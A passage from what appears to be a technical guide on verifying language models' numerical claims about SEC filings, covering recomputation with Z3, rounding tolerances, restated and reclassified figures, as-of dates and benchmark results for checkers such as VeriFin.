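3. **Establish the formula.** The program looks for a formula in the question, then in the filing's calculation relationships, then in a registry of standard measures, and finally in the filing's text. It never takes the formula from the answer.
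4. **Write the constraints.** The program turns the inputs, the formula and the claim into conditions that must all hold.
5. **Solve.** Z3, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, tests them.

Suppose a model claims that Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025 were $62,151 million. The filing declares that this total consists of research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs. In millions of dollars, the conditions are:

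research and development = 34,550

selling, general and administrative = 27,601

total = research and development + selling, general and administrative

|total − claim| ≤ 0.5

The total is 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151, so all four conditions hold and the verdict is "verified". If the claim were $61,151 million, no total could satisfy them all, and the verdict would be "violated". Z3 can then list the conflicting conditions, so a reader can see which filed values and formula the claim contradicts. If the program couldn't find one of the two costs, it would abstain.

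A calculation this simple doesn't need Z3. Guan and colleagues checked questions from the same benchmark by direct recomputation and also got good results. Z3 guarantees only that the verdict follows from the conditions, so the verdict can still be wrong if the inputs or formula from steps 2 and 3 are wrong.

Taking values from the filed facts also avoids copying errors. Apple's income statement as printed in *VeriFin* shows other income of 321, while the copy on the data website edgar.tools shows −321. Only the negative figure fits Apple's operating income of 133,050 and pre-tax income of 132,729. A checker that relied on the printed version would calculate a pre-tax income of 133,371.

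The list of conflicting conditions may also help the model correct its answer. With this feedback, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt, compared with 6.5% when it was only told to try again. The two figures come from different sets of answers, though, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much the feedback helped.

### Three tolerance rules

Apple reports in millions, so the 0.5 in the last condition is half a unit of the filing's last digit. Zhu and colleagues instead round the calculated result to the precision of the claim, and *FinGround* allows a difference of 0.5%. The table applies all three rules to Apple's total of $62,151 million.

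| Claim | Difference, in millions | Half a unit of the filing's last digit (±0.5) | The claim's own rounding | 0.5% band (±311) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $62,151 million | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| $62.2 billion | 49 | fail | pass | pass |
| $62.1 billion | 51 | fail | fail | pass |
| $62.4 billion | 249 | fail | fail | pass |

A tolerance of half a unit in the filing's last digit suits numbers that go into a spreadsheet or database, where people expect the full reported figure and later calculations depend on it. It is too strict for ordinary writing. As *VeriFin* describes it, the rule rejects "$62.2 billion", which is how most people would write the number. It also doesn't define a tolerance for a growth rate that the filing doesn't print, because there is no last digit to base it on.

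The best default for checking text is to round the filed figure to the claim's precision. For Apple's $62.151 billion, this rule accepts $62.2 billion and rejects $62.1 billion. But it gives very round numbers a wide tolerance. *FAITH* compares two numbers at the coarser of their precisions and treats zeros at the end of a number as rounding, so "$60 billion" would match $62.151 billion. A checker can prevent this by also setting a maximum difference, such as 1%, and sending claims whose rounding allows a larger difference to a person.

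A 0.5% tolerance is useful for quickly finding large errors, such as a wrong unit, and for checking claims qualified with "roughly". It shouldn't be enough to approve an exact claim, because a figure for Apple's expenses could be off by up to $311 million and still pass.

The same band can be too strict for percentages. Apple's operating expenses grew by 8.15%, which rounds to 8.2%. The difference of 0.05 percentage points is 0.6% of 8.15, so a band of 0.5% of the correct value rejects a correctly rounded claim.

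Wider tolerances also miss more errors. *FinVerBench* inserted errors into financial statements and tested a program that checks 15 accounting relationships. The program caught 52.8% of the errors with a tolerance of 0.01%, 38.6% with 1% and 21.5% with 5%. It raised no false alarms at any setting, but only because the test used relationships that held exactly in the correct statements. Real filings contain rounding differences, so some tolerance is necessary.

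That tolerance should cover only rounding. It isn't a test of whether an error is small enough to ignore, since SEC staff guidance, which *FinVerBench* cites, cautions against using a numerical threshold alone to decide what matters to investors.

### When the inputs are rounded

Companies round the figures they print, so a checker that recomputes from those figures can get a result slightly different from the company's. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* gives the example of a company with debtors of €12,141,123 and cash of €45,441,321, which add up to €57,582,444. Rounded to the nearest €0.1 million, the three figures are €12.1 million, €45.4 million and €57.6 million. Each is rounded correctly, but the first two add up to €57.5 million. A checker that adds the rounded parts and allows a difference of only €0.05 million, half the rounding unit, would reject the correct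 total.

The solution is to treat each rounded figure as a range. According to XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, a value v rounded to d decimal places stands for any number from v − 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ to v + 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ. For the example, in millions of euros:

| | Printed figure | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtors | 12.1 | 12.05 | 12.15 |
| Cash | 45.4 | 45.35 | 45.45 |
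| Sum of the two | 57.5 | 57.40 | 57.60 |
| Reported total | 57.6 | 57.55 | 57.65 |

The last two ranges overlap between 57.55 and 57.60, so the figures are consistent. XBRL International finalised this method in February 2023 to stop the false warnings that its older check gave on rounded figures.

Rounding matters most when the figures are small. Suppose a company's sales rose from $12 million to $13 million, both rounded to the nearest million. The printed figures give growth of 8.3%, but true growth could be anywhere from 0% (12.5 to 12.5) to 17.4% (11.5 to 13.5), so a checker can't use the printed figures to reject a claim that sales rose by 5%. For Apple's operating margin, the same calculation gives a range too narrow to matter in practice.

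The same problem arises in the longer shopping centre calculation. Without Gemini's intermediate rounding, the figures give $20.1 million, while the annual report gives $20.2 million. Because the inputs are rounded, the true answer could be anywhere from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million, so a checker with a strict tolerance would reject the company's own number.

XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), an automatic rule that took effect in June 2026, checks whether the ratios companies tag in their filings fall within an allowed range. In its example, net income of $123,000 divided by 100,000 shares gives $1.23 a share, so the rule flags a reported $1.25. It allows an extra cent for per-share figures and skips the check if either input is missing or zero.

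The same approach works for a model's claims. The checker calculates the range that the inputs allow and the range that the claim's rounding allows, and accepts the claim if the two overlap. If the filing includes the derived figure, it is better to compare the claim with that figure, because this avoids the uncertainty from rounded inputs.

Some systems do not account for how the company rounded its figures. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), which checks the consistency of XBRL filings, uses a fixed tolerance of 0.01. For amounts in dollars, this is one cent, so a $1 million difference caused by rounding counts as an error.

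### Totals with missing parts

Rounding explains few of the totals that don't add up in annual reports. In *Reclassified to Conform*, Martin (2026) tested 104,408 declared totals from 2,826 reports by 200 American companies. As declared, 87.7% added up exactly, and allowing for rounding resolved only 442 more. In another 9,561 cases, one of the declared parts had no number for the period. When every part had a number, 98.7% of the totals added up.

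When part of a total is missing, the checker should abstain rather than count the part as zero. *AUDITFLOW* skips any total with a missing part. *FinVerBench* shows that leaving parts out can cause false alarms. When its program checked 30 relationships instead of 15, it caught every inserted error but also flagged every correct statement. Some of the added relationships were incomplete. One treated capital spending as a company's entire cash flow from investing, leaving out acquisitions and purchases of securities.

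Even a sum that includes every component can differ from the printed total because the company made a mistake. Martin notes that the SEC's filing system accepts reports whose totals don't add up. If the claim matches the printed total but not the sum of its parts, the checker should report both results instead of recording a model error.

### VeriFin's results

Hall, Shome and Eiers tested *VeriFin* on answers from six language models to three sets of questions, which makes 18 settings. It made no false accepts in any of them. The question sets are:

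- XBRLFiling, 600 questions that they built from the annual reports of 28 American companies
- 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench
- 403 questions from TAT-DQA, a set based on tables and text in financial reports

For four of the six models, they compared it with three other checkers. The first was a model judge, a language model that reads the question, evidence and answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The second, FinDVer, retrieves ten passages, then has a language model reason step by step and give a verdict. The third, VerifierFC, generates ten lines of reasoning and uses a trained model to choose the best. The table shows how many wrong answers each checker accepted from two of the answering models.

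| Answers from | Checker | XBRLFiling | FinanceBench | TAT-DQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Model judge | 87 | 23 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinDVer | 34 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | VerifierFC | 27 | 5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B | *VeriFin* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Model judge | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinDVer | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | VerifierFC | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | *VeriFin* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*VeriFin* also accepted many correct answers, which matters because a checker could avoid false accepts by rejecting everything. From Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling, *VeriFin* accepted 304 correct ones, while the model judge accepted 166. VerifierFC reached a decision on only 28.7% of the same answers.

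The comparison is between whole systems that used different evidence. *VeriFin* could look up filed XBRL facts, while the other three worked from retrieved text. FinDVer ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and VerifierFC on GPT-4o mini, so newer models might narrow the gap. The results support using filed facts, but they don't show that a judge with the same facts would do as badly.

### False rejects and abstentions

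The false-accept figure of zero does not include correct answers that *VeriFin* rejected. The table shows the outcomes for each model's 600 answers on XBRLFiling and the checker's coverage (the share of claims on which it reached a decision) on FinanceBench.

| Answers from | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Abstained | Coverage on FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
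| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 482 | 10 | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 | 460 | 16 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 49 | 107 | 8 | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 70.1% |

For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, 37 of the 40 rejected answers were correct. The checker made fewer false rejects with GPT-5.5 than with any other model, but most of its rejections were false because there were only three wrong answers to find. On TAT-DQA, it rejected 28 correct answers from GPT-5.5 and about 13 wrong ones. Anyone using such a checker with a strong model should treat a rejection as a reason to look at the filing, not as proof of an error.

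Some false rejects came from mistakes in setting up the calculation. In one case the checker tested a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for fiscal 2026. In another it subtracted depreciation from a property and equipment figure that was already net of depreciation. Other false rejects came from inconsistent signs. The solver can't detect such mistakes, because it takes the inputs and formula as given.

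The checker abstained on 18% to 51% of the FinanceBench questions, depending on the answering model. Sometimes it couldn't find a supported formula, or the model hadn't given a usable number. In several cases the right values were in the filing, but the checker couldn't connect them to the financial concepts in the question.

### What the confidence intervals mean

*VeriFin* had a precision of 100% in every setting, meaning that every accepted answer with a known reference was correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers it accepted. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true precision that is reasonably compatible with the result. If all n accepted answers are correct, the lower end of the interval is:

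lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

On FinanceBench, the checker accepted ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B, all correct. The lower limit on precision is 0.025^(1/10), or 69.2%, because at that precision ten correct answers in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, 560 correct answers give a lower limit of 99.3%.

These limits describe how far to trust an accepted answer, not how well the checker catches wrong ones. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers on XBRLFiling, so although the checker caught all three, it could still let through anywhere from 0% to 71% of wrong answers. The weaker models provide much more evidence, since the checker rejected hundreds of their wrong answers and accepted none. However, those errors may be easier to catch.

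The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. With 600 questions from 28 companies, many questions share a filing, so one unusual filing could affect several results. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### How much the benchmarks favour VeriFin

XBRLFiling is an easy test for this method because Hall, Shome and Eiers built it from the same calculation relationships that *VeriFin* uses to check answers, so every question has a formula in the filing. This helps explain why the checker reached a decision on at least 97.3% of XBRLFiling answers but no more than 82.1% of FinanceBench answers.

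The benchmark also covers only 15 measures, such as operating expenses and total liabilities, and none of them is a ratio or a growth rate. Companies usually print these totals, so a checker working on a real report could often look them up. The benchmark hides them so that the model has to calculate them.

FinanceBench is a better test of unfamiliar questions, but it isn't completely independent, because 19 of the 59 financial-measure entries in *VeriFin*'s registry are specific to it. A user with different questions wouldn't benefit from those entries, and might see more abstentions or wrong formulas. For TAT-DQA, the researchers kept only questions that passed eligibility checks and had a matching SEC filing with XBRL data.

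Guan and colleagues provide a partial outside test with a system that also finds filed facts and recomputes the answer. They ran it on the same candidate answers for XBRLFiling and FinanceBench. On XBRLFiling, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. On FinanceBench, four of the 33 answers it accepted were wrong, a precision of 87.9%. The values in those four answers appeared in the benchmark's written reference answers or could be derived from them, so some of the errors may reflect different readings of the question.

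This result suggests that recomputation is very reliable for totals whose formula is in the filing, and less reliable when someone has to choose the formula. It came from a different system, so it doesn't show that *VeriFin* would make the same errors.

### Measures with no agreed formula

Free cash flow is a typical problem because companies can define it differently. Gap defines it as cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment, but other companies can subtract more. Suppose a company has cash from operations of $1,000 million, spends $300 million on property and equipment, and repays $80 million on leases. Its free cash flow is $700 million under Gap's definition and $620 million if it also subtracts the lease repayments. Both calculations are correct, and no tolerance for rounding would cover the difference.

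The verdict can then depend on the order in which a checker looks for formulas. *VeriFin* uses its registry of standard measures before it looks for a definition in the filing's text. This is reasonable for a measure with a settled meaning, but for free cash flow, a standard formula could override the company's own and lead the checker to reject the $620 million the company reported. For non-GAAP measures, the checker should look first at the company's reconciliation.

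Ordinary ratios can be just as unclear. One agent, asked how important Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's and got 19.1%. The data set that Guan and colleagues used marks this as wrong because its expected answer, 17.5%, divides by the combined revenue of the reportable segments. A reader could defend either figure. Since 19.1% is correct as a share of company revenue but not as a share of segment revenue, the checker should use the denominator that the claim names.

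Beskorovainyi found that a company can declare several formulas for the same total, each with a different set of parts, in different sections of its XBRL data. His program chose the set with the most reported parts, which is practical but doesn't guarantee that the set is the right one.

When a claim doesn't give a formula, the checker should use the company's published definition and state it in the verdict. If the company hasn't published one, the checker can calculate the figure under each common definition. In the example, "free cash flow was positive" is true under both definitions, so the checker can accept it. It should abstain on "free cash flow was $620 million" and report that the figure is $700 million before lease repayments and $620 million after them.

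## Deciding between filings that disagree or are out of date

A checker can have the right company, measure, period and formula and still find two different official figures. Companies correct their accounts, reclassify line items, sell divisions and split their shares, and any of these can make a later filing report a different number from an earlier one. The checker has to find out why the figures differ before choosing one.

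Models that search the web often run into such conflicts. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a live search tool and asked it 50 questions, each about a single figure in an American company's filings. On 38 of them, it found the right company but scored zero because its number differed from the one in the filing. This happened even though the researchers had added the fiscal year to every question. The conflicting figures came from original and amended annual reports, GAAP and adjusted results, and data websites with differing numbers.

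Some of the 38 answers may have been defensible, because the test accepted only one value per question. Chen and colleagues point out that an original figure and a restated one can each be correct according to its own source. The same model averaged 0.79 out of 1 when it searched a collection of filings, compared with 0.19 on the open web. But that collection contained only the filings behind the test questions, which removed most of the conflicting figures.

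### Six reasons for a difference

| Reason | Example | One figure | The other | Figure to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement after an error | MicroStrategy's 1999 revenue | $205.3 million | $151.3 million | the corrected one |
| Reclassification | Apple's "other" financing cash flow, fiscal 2020 | −$126 million | $754 million | the one whose definition the claim uses |
| Discontinued operations | one company's administrative expenses | $10.1 million | $76.3 million | the one with the claim's scope |
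| Stock split | AIM ImmunoTech's loss per share | $0.12 | $30.92 | either, once both use the same share count |
| Preliminary release, then final report | Citigroup's 2013 net income | $13.9 billion | $13.7 billion | the annual report's |
| Revised statistics | American jobs added in June 2025 | 147,000 | 14,000 | the latest, unless the claim names a release |

In 2000, the software company MicroStrategy cut its reported 1999 revenue by about a quarter because it had counted some sales too early. Citigroup announced its 2013 profit in January 2014, then discovered a fraud at its Mexican subsidiary before filing its annual report. The figure in the annual report takes precedence over the one in the January release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of June 2025 job growth in July and cut it by 133,000 a month later.

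The size of the gap between two figures doesn't show why they differ. Citigroup's two figures differ by less than 2%, which could look like rounding, while AIM ImmunoTech's differ by a factor of 258, which looks like a unit error.

### Stock splits and discontinued operations

In a reverse split, a company combines several old shares into one new share. If k old shares become one, then:

loss per new share = k × loss per old share

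For AIM ImmunoTech, k would have to be about 258 (30.92 ÷ 0.12), or between 247 and 269 allowing for rounding in the $0.12. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to reverse splits and changes in the number of shares but don't give the split ratio. If the real ratio is outside that range, the two figures must also differ in another way, such as the period they cover.

A checker can compare the company's total loss in the two sources, because a split changes the number of shares but not the total loss. If the totals match, the checker can look up the split ratio, convert both per-share figures to the same basis and compare them. If the totals differ, a split can't fully explain the discrepancy.

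A checker can also be too suspicious of stock splits. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, includes a portfolio with a stock whose price correctly reflects a split. An agent fails that part of the task if it treats the price as a reason to hold back the client's reports.

Discontinued operations are parts of a business that a company has sold, closed or is about to sell. Under GAAP, the company reports the results of these operations on a separate line and adjusts the earlier years in the same report to match. Reported revenue for an earlier year can therefore fall sharply without any error. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the filing gave administrative expenses of $10.1 million, while the web answer was $76.3 million because it included the expenses of the discontinued operations.

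A claim about administrative expenses normally refers to the line with that name on the income statement, so the checker should use $10.1 million. The higher figure might have been right at the time if the writer used a report published before the company separated those operations. The checker needs the date of the claim to tell these cases apart.

### When a company withdraws its figures

An American company that decides investors should no longer rely on its published financial statements must announce this on Form 8-K, under Item 4.02. It generally has four business days to do so (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026, *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*). The notice names the periods affected and describes the problem, but the corrected figures often come weeks or months later. Until then, a checker shouldn't mark a claim as supported by the old figure. It should abstain and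 report that the company has withdrawn the figure.

Efe and colleagues collected 8,903 Item 4.02 filings from 2005 to 2024, an average of about 445 a year, but the number varies from year to year. In 2021, many special-purpose acquisition companies, shell companies that raise money to buy a private business, restated their accounts after SEC staff published a statement on how to treat their warrants. Those restatements have little to do with the revenue or profit of an ordinary business, so the average is a poor guide to how often restatements affect a typical claim.

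The count also leaves out smaller corrections. If a company judges that an error wasn't material, it can correct the old figures in its next report without an Item 4.02 notice. A checker that looks only for notices will miss these corrections, so it also has to compare the figure with later filings that show the same period.

Restatements often affect very recent figures. For 109 restatements, Efe and colleagues identified the company's last earnings call held at least eight days before the restatement notice. In 98 of those calls, executives presented results that the company later restated. A claim based on one of these calls could match the newest official figures exactly and still need correcting within a year.

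A checker should search again for Item 4.02 notices after giving a verdict. EDGAR lists the item numbers for each 8-K, so a program can find new notices without reading every filing. It must then read the notice to see which periods are affected, since a company may withdraw its figures for two quarters and leave the rest unchanged.

### Lines that move between filings

Reclassification is harder to detect because companies don't file a special form for it. Apple's fiscal 2021 report shows $880 million from issuing shares and −$126 million for other financing activities in fiscal 2020. The next report has no line for issuing shares and shows $754 million for other financing activities for that year, because Apple had combined the two lines (−126 + 880 = 754). Both reports were correct, and total cash used in financing was $86,820 million in each.

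Martin developed a method for tracing lines through such changes. It relies on the overlap between annual reports, which normally show three years of income and cash flow. When two reports cover the same year under different lines, a program can separate changes in presentation from changes in the business. The method has four steps:

1. **Join the lines that clearly continue.** If a tag has the same values for the shared years in two consecutive reports, the program treats it as one line. Where such a run stops or starts, it leaves a loose end.
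2. **List possible explanations.** A company might have renamed a line, split it, merged several or moved one into another. Most explanations must pass an arithmetic test, as −126 + 880 = 754 does for Apple.
3. **Choose the cheapest set.** Each explanation has a price, which rises with the number of words and figures that changed and falls with the evidence that they match.
4. **Build the history.** The program joins the pieces into rows and records which filing each number came from.

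In the third step, the program minimises this total:

total price = prices of the chosen explanations + prices of the loose ends they leave unexplained

No two chosen explanations may use the same loose end. This prevents the program from using one vanished line to explain two different changes.

Tesla's accounts show why the program needs penalties as well as arithmetic. Its 2015 report gave automotive revenue of $3,741.0 million. For the same year, the 2016 report gave automotive revenue of $3,431.6 million, a new leasing line of $309.4 million and a new total of $3,741.0 million. Tesla may have taken leasing out of the old line and added a total, or it may have turned the old line into the total and added two new lines below it. Both explanations fit every number, but they lead to different histories for "automotive revenue". Martin set the penalties by trial and error, and says that different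 penalties could lead to a different choice.

Such changes are common. In a random sample of 200 American companies, the method found that 194 had split, merged or otherwise reshaped a line at least once. It found such a change from the previous year in 14% of income statements and 22% of cash flow statements.

To test the method, Martin compared its results for 124 of the companies with a commercial data vendor's series. Following each tag alone matched 83.6% of the vendor's 59,371 values, and the full method matched 91.2%. Nearly all the gain came from values that the simpler approach couldn't find. When both approaches produced a number, they agreed with the vendor almost equally often (96.5% and 96.6%).

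A checker testing one figure therefore doesn't need the full method. It can open the filings that cover the figure's year and see whether the value changed. The method is more useful for a claim about ten or fifteen years, but it can't detect that a company changed what a line includes if the filings give the same figures for the years they share.

### Comparisons across years

A growth rate can be wrong even when both of its inputs come from official filings. In Tesla's 2015 report, automotive revenue rose from $3,007.0 million in 2014 to $3,741.0 million in 2015. A program that takes the 2014 figure from that report and the 2015 figure from the same tag in the next year's report will use $3,431.6 million for 2015 instead.

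| Source of the 2015 figure | 2014 | 2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 report, leasing included | 3,007.0 | 3,741.0 | 24.4% |
| 2016 report, leasing left out | 3,007.0 | 3,431.6 | 14.1% |

The second growth rate is wrong because only the 2014 figure includes leasing. The checker should take both years from the same filing when one filing shows both. For longer periods, it must abstain unless it can confirm that the definition stayed the same.

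Models also make more basic mistakes with years. *Fin-RATE* has 2,500 questions about how one company changed over several years, and gave 17 models the relevant passages. It rated 43.5% of answers from the best model, GPT-5 with web search, as fully correct, compared with 85.9% for human experts. Another 31.6% of GPT-5's answers were accurate but incomplete. One model found the right two percentages for a company's revenue by region, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years and reported a rise instead of a fall.

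Across all 17 models, average accuracy fell from 28.8% on questions about a single passage to 14.4% on questions about several years. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so the fall came mostly from weaker models. The abstract makes a binding error when it gives the drop for questions about several years as 18.6 percentage points, which the results table shows was the drop for comparisons between companies. The correct figure is 14.35 percentage points.

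*Fin-RATE* covers strategy and risk as well as numbers, and language models graded the answers, so its scores aren't error rates for financial figures. Its search tests are more relevant to a checker. Keyword search found passages from the right years 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for search by meaning. Annual reports repeat much of their wording from year to year, so search by meaning can easily return last year's version of a paragraph. Filtering by date before searching would avoid many of these mistakes.

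### Amendments to Form 13F

Investment managers can correct a Form 13F report with two kinds of amendment, and the cover page shows which one they have chosen. A restatement replaces the earlier table. The other kind adds new holdings to it. Suppose a manager first reports 100,000 shares of company A and 200,000 of company B:

| | Restatement | New holdings |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment lists | A: 100,000; B: 250,000 | C: 50,000 |
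| Correct treatment | replace the first table | add the row to the first table |
| Correct holdings | A: 100,000; B: 250,000 | A: 100,000; B: 200,000; C: 50,000 |
| Result of mixing them up | A: 200,000; B: 450,000 | C: 50,000 only |

In the last row, a program that adds a restatement to the original filing counts the shares twice. A program that treats an amendment listing only new holdings as a replacement will report that the manager sold everything else. If there are several amendments, the checker should apply them in the order the manager filed them.

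Managers sometimes add holdings to a report late because the SEC had allowed them to keep a position confidential, for example while they were still buying. A claim about a manager's total holding at the end of a quarter can then match the first report but be too low when checked against the filings months later, even though the quarter-end position never changed.

If a manager reported its September 2022 holdings on time and added a row in February 2023, the checker also has to convert the values to the same unit before adding them, because the unit on Form 13F changed between the two filings.

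### Revisions that agents miss

Government statistics are a useful test of whether AI agents look for revisions, because agencies routinely update them. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly since. Many of the figures changed in later issues. The agents tended to stop at the first plausible value and miss later revisions, even when instructed to use the latest figure.

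Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered an average of 34.1% of the 133 questions correctly. Missed revisions were only one cause of the errors. Many of the pages are scans, and 62% of the questions require analysis beyond basic arithmetic. Databricks also made the set harder by removing questions that earlier agents had answered correctly.

Newer agents do better on similar material. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 70 questions about scanned Treasury records and told them to use the latest revision. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of attempts correct. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure. The questions and documents differ from those in *OfficeQA Pro*, so the higher score doesn't show how much better agents have become at finding revisions.

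The latest document can also contain a mistake. In seven of the 70 tasks, the printed figure conflicted with the totals in its own table, and Tambi and colleagues based the correct answer on the totals. A checker for company filings should report such a conflict rather than replace the printed number.

*Muted Distillation* (2026) includes a sensible instruction that agents should use the most recent revision unless the question names a date or document, and should "not rely on the first matching value". Since earlier agents ignored similar instructions, a program should enforce this one. It can collect every matching value with its publication date and stop the agent if it has found only one value and has not searched later issues.

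### Stale figures

A figure can also be out of date even when no filings conflict. This happens when a model repeats an old number from its training data, uses an old copy of a page or misses a newer report.

Models that can search still sometimes answer from memory. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5 mini decide whether to search, 17% of its answers across all subjects had no source, compared with only 3% of its answers to questions about company filings. Outdated memory is therefore probably a smaller problem for models that can search than for those that can't. However, GPT-5 mini still got most individual figures wrong when it searched.

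A search can return an out-of-date page because some search services store a copy of each page and reuse it for later queries. Tavily, which supplies search results to AI systems, does this, according to Chen and colleagues. If a company corrects a figure after the service has copied the page, the model may still receive the old figure. A checker can avoid this by fetching the filing directly from the regulator.

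A model can also mix old and new figures within one answer. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity every month from April 2025 to January 2026 on the 35 companies in the country's main share index (*Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, 2026). In one case, a model used 2025 earnings per share with a share price from 2024. Suppose the price was €20 in 2024 and €30 in 2025, and the 2025 earnings were €2 a share. Both inputs are genuine figures, but the mixed calculation gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 10 instead of 15.

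The chatbots also reused results from earlier in a conversation. When the researchers pointed out an error, some acknowledged it but kept using the wrong figure. The models improved over the ten months, but Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk still found problems with data retrieval in January 2026. Their study describes the kinds of mistake these tools make but doesn't report error rates.

Words such as "latest" and "current" need their own check. A claim that Apple's latest annual revenue is $416.2 billion, its figure for fiscal 2025, stops being correct when Apple publishes its results for fiscal 2026. The amount would still match the 2025 filing, so the checker also has to find out whether Apple had published a newer annual figure by the time the model wrote the claim. If it had, the checker should report that the amount is right for fiscal 2025 but no longer the latest.

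The newest information may be in a less formal document than the one the model used. In one *DAYJOB* task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, and a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. Similarly, a public company might use an 8-K to change the forecast in its last annual report. A checker that ranks documents only by formality would choose the old figure.

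### The as-of rule

Every reported number has two dates: the period it describes and the date of the filing that contains it. To judge a claim, the checker needs a third, the as-of date. It can then apply this rule:

figure on record at date t = the value in the latest filing, made on or before t, that reports the item for that period

If the company had withdrawn the value by date t and hadn't yet replaced it, no figure is on record, so the checker abstains.

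The same claim can be right on one date and wrong on another. Take the statement "Apple's other financing activities used $126 million in fiscal 2020":

| As-of date | Latest annual report showing fiscal 2020 | Figure on record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2021 | fiscal 2021 | −$126 million | supported |
| 1 December 2022 | fiscal 2022 | $754 million | contradicted |
| 1 December 2023 | fiscal 2022 | $754 million | contradicted |

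The figure on record is the same in the last two rows because Apple's report for fiscal 2023 no longer shows fiscal 2020. A checker that opened only the newest report would not find the fiscal 2020 figure and might conclude that Apple had never disclosed it.

"Contradicted" is accurate in December 2022, but the verdict should include a note that Apple now includes money from issuing shares in the same line. The writer needs this detail to correct the claim, and without it might think Apple had made an error.

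If the text names a date or document, that sets the as-of date. For example, if a text about Apple says "according to its fiscal 2021 report", the checker should use that report, even if Apple later presented that line item differently. If the text names neither, the best choice is the date the model wrote it, which for a live chatbot is normally the day of the answer.

### The latest filing or what was known then

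Using the latest filing is simpler and suits someone about to act on a number. An investor valuing a company today needs the corrected revenue, even if a report written last year was accurate at the time. The latest filing also shows recent years under the same definitions, which makes growth rates easier to check.

But the latest figure isn't always the best one. Martin found that Palantir attached three years of cash flow numbers to the wrong lines in its fiscal 2021 report and moved them back in 2023. Between those dates, a checker that always preferred the newest tagged values would have replaced correct numbers with wrong ones. The latest filing also covers only a few years, so a long series has to combine figures from several reports.

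Checking a figure against what was known when it was written is fairer to the writer. If a model correctly reported a company's revenue in March and the company restated it in June, the model didn't make a mistake in March. *FinGround* raised false alarms on restated figures, which can happen when a checker has both numbers and no rule for choosing between them. Historical research needs this approach too. To predict restatements, Efe and colleagues used the values companies had originally reported before each call, because the corrected values would have included information that wasn't available at the time.

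A checker that uses an as-of date can keep approving a figure that the company has since withdrawn. A reader who sees the figure marked "supported" may not notice that the as-of date was a year ago. The checker also needs every version of the figure with its filing date, which rules out sources that keep only the latest version, such as the SEC's Frames service.

The best default is to give both results. The main verdict should use the as-of date, followed by a line on whether the record has changed since. For the Apple claim, this could read: "Supported on 1 December 2021. Apple has since combined this line with money from issuing shares, and the figure is now $754 million." If the product has room for only one result, it should use the latest figure for questions about the present and the older one for questions about what someone knew or reported in the past.

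A program, rather than the language model, should select the filing by date, because the model may remember what happened later. Efe and colleagues removed company and personal names from transcripts of earnings calls and asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify the companies. It gave the exact stock ticker for 66% of them. A model like this could recognise a company in a 2021 document and recall that the company restated its figures in 2022, even if told to use only what was known in 2021.

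## What automated checkers miss and what they flag wrongly

Checkers fail in different ways because they use different evidence. For example, a program that searches for a quotation doesn't check the column heading, while a language model asked to judge a figure may flag a total because it doesn't have all the parts. The table compares five kinds of checker.

| Checker | How it decides | Cost | Main weakness |
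|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation check | a program confirms that the quoted line is in the filing and contains the number | almost nothing | passes a real number with the wrong meaning |
| Recomputation | a program calculates the figure from filed facts | model calls to set up the calculation, plus the filing's data | abstains or errs when the formula is unclear |
| Model judge | a language model reads the claim and the evidence | at least one model call per claim | verdicts depend heavily on the prompt and evidence |
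| Trained detector | a model learns from answers marked right or wrong | labelled examples and a computer to run it on | may learn quirks of the examples |
| Internal-state probe | a short formula scores the answering model's internal activity | almost nothing per answer, but needs access to the model itself | ranks answers without checking them |

*VeriFin* compared recomputation with a model judge on the same answers. Recomputation needs filed facts and a known formula, so other checkers have to cover claims that lack either one.

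### Genuine quotations with the wrong number

Nandula's benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings from 45 large American companies. Each question names an item, a company and a period, and comes with three pages from a filing. One of the pages contains the answer for 875 questions, and the right response to the other 125 is "not found" because none of their pages contains it.

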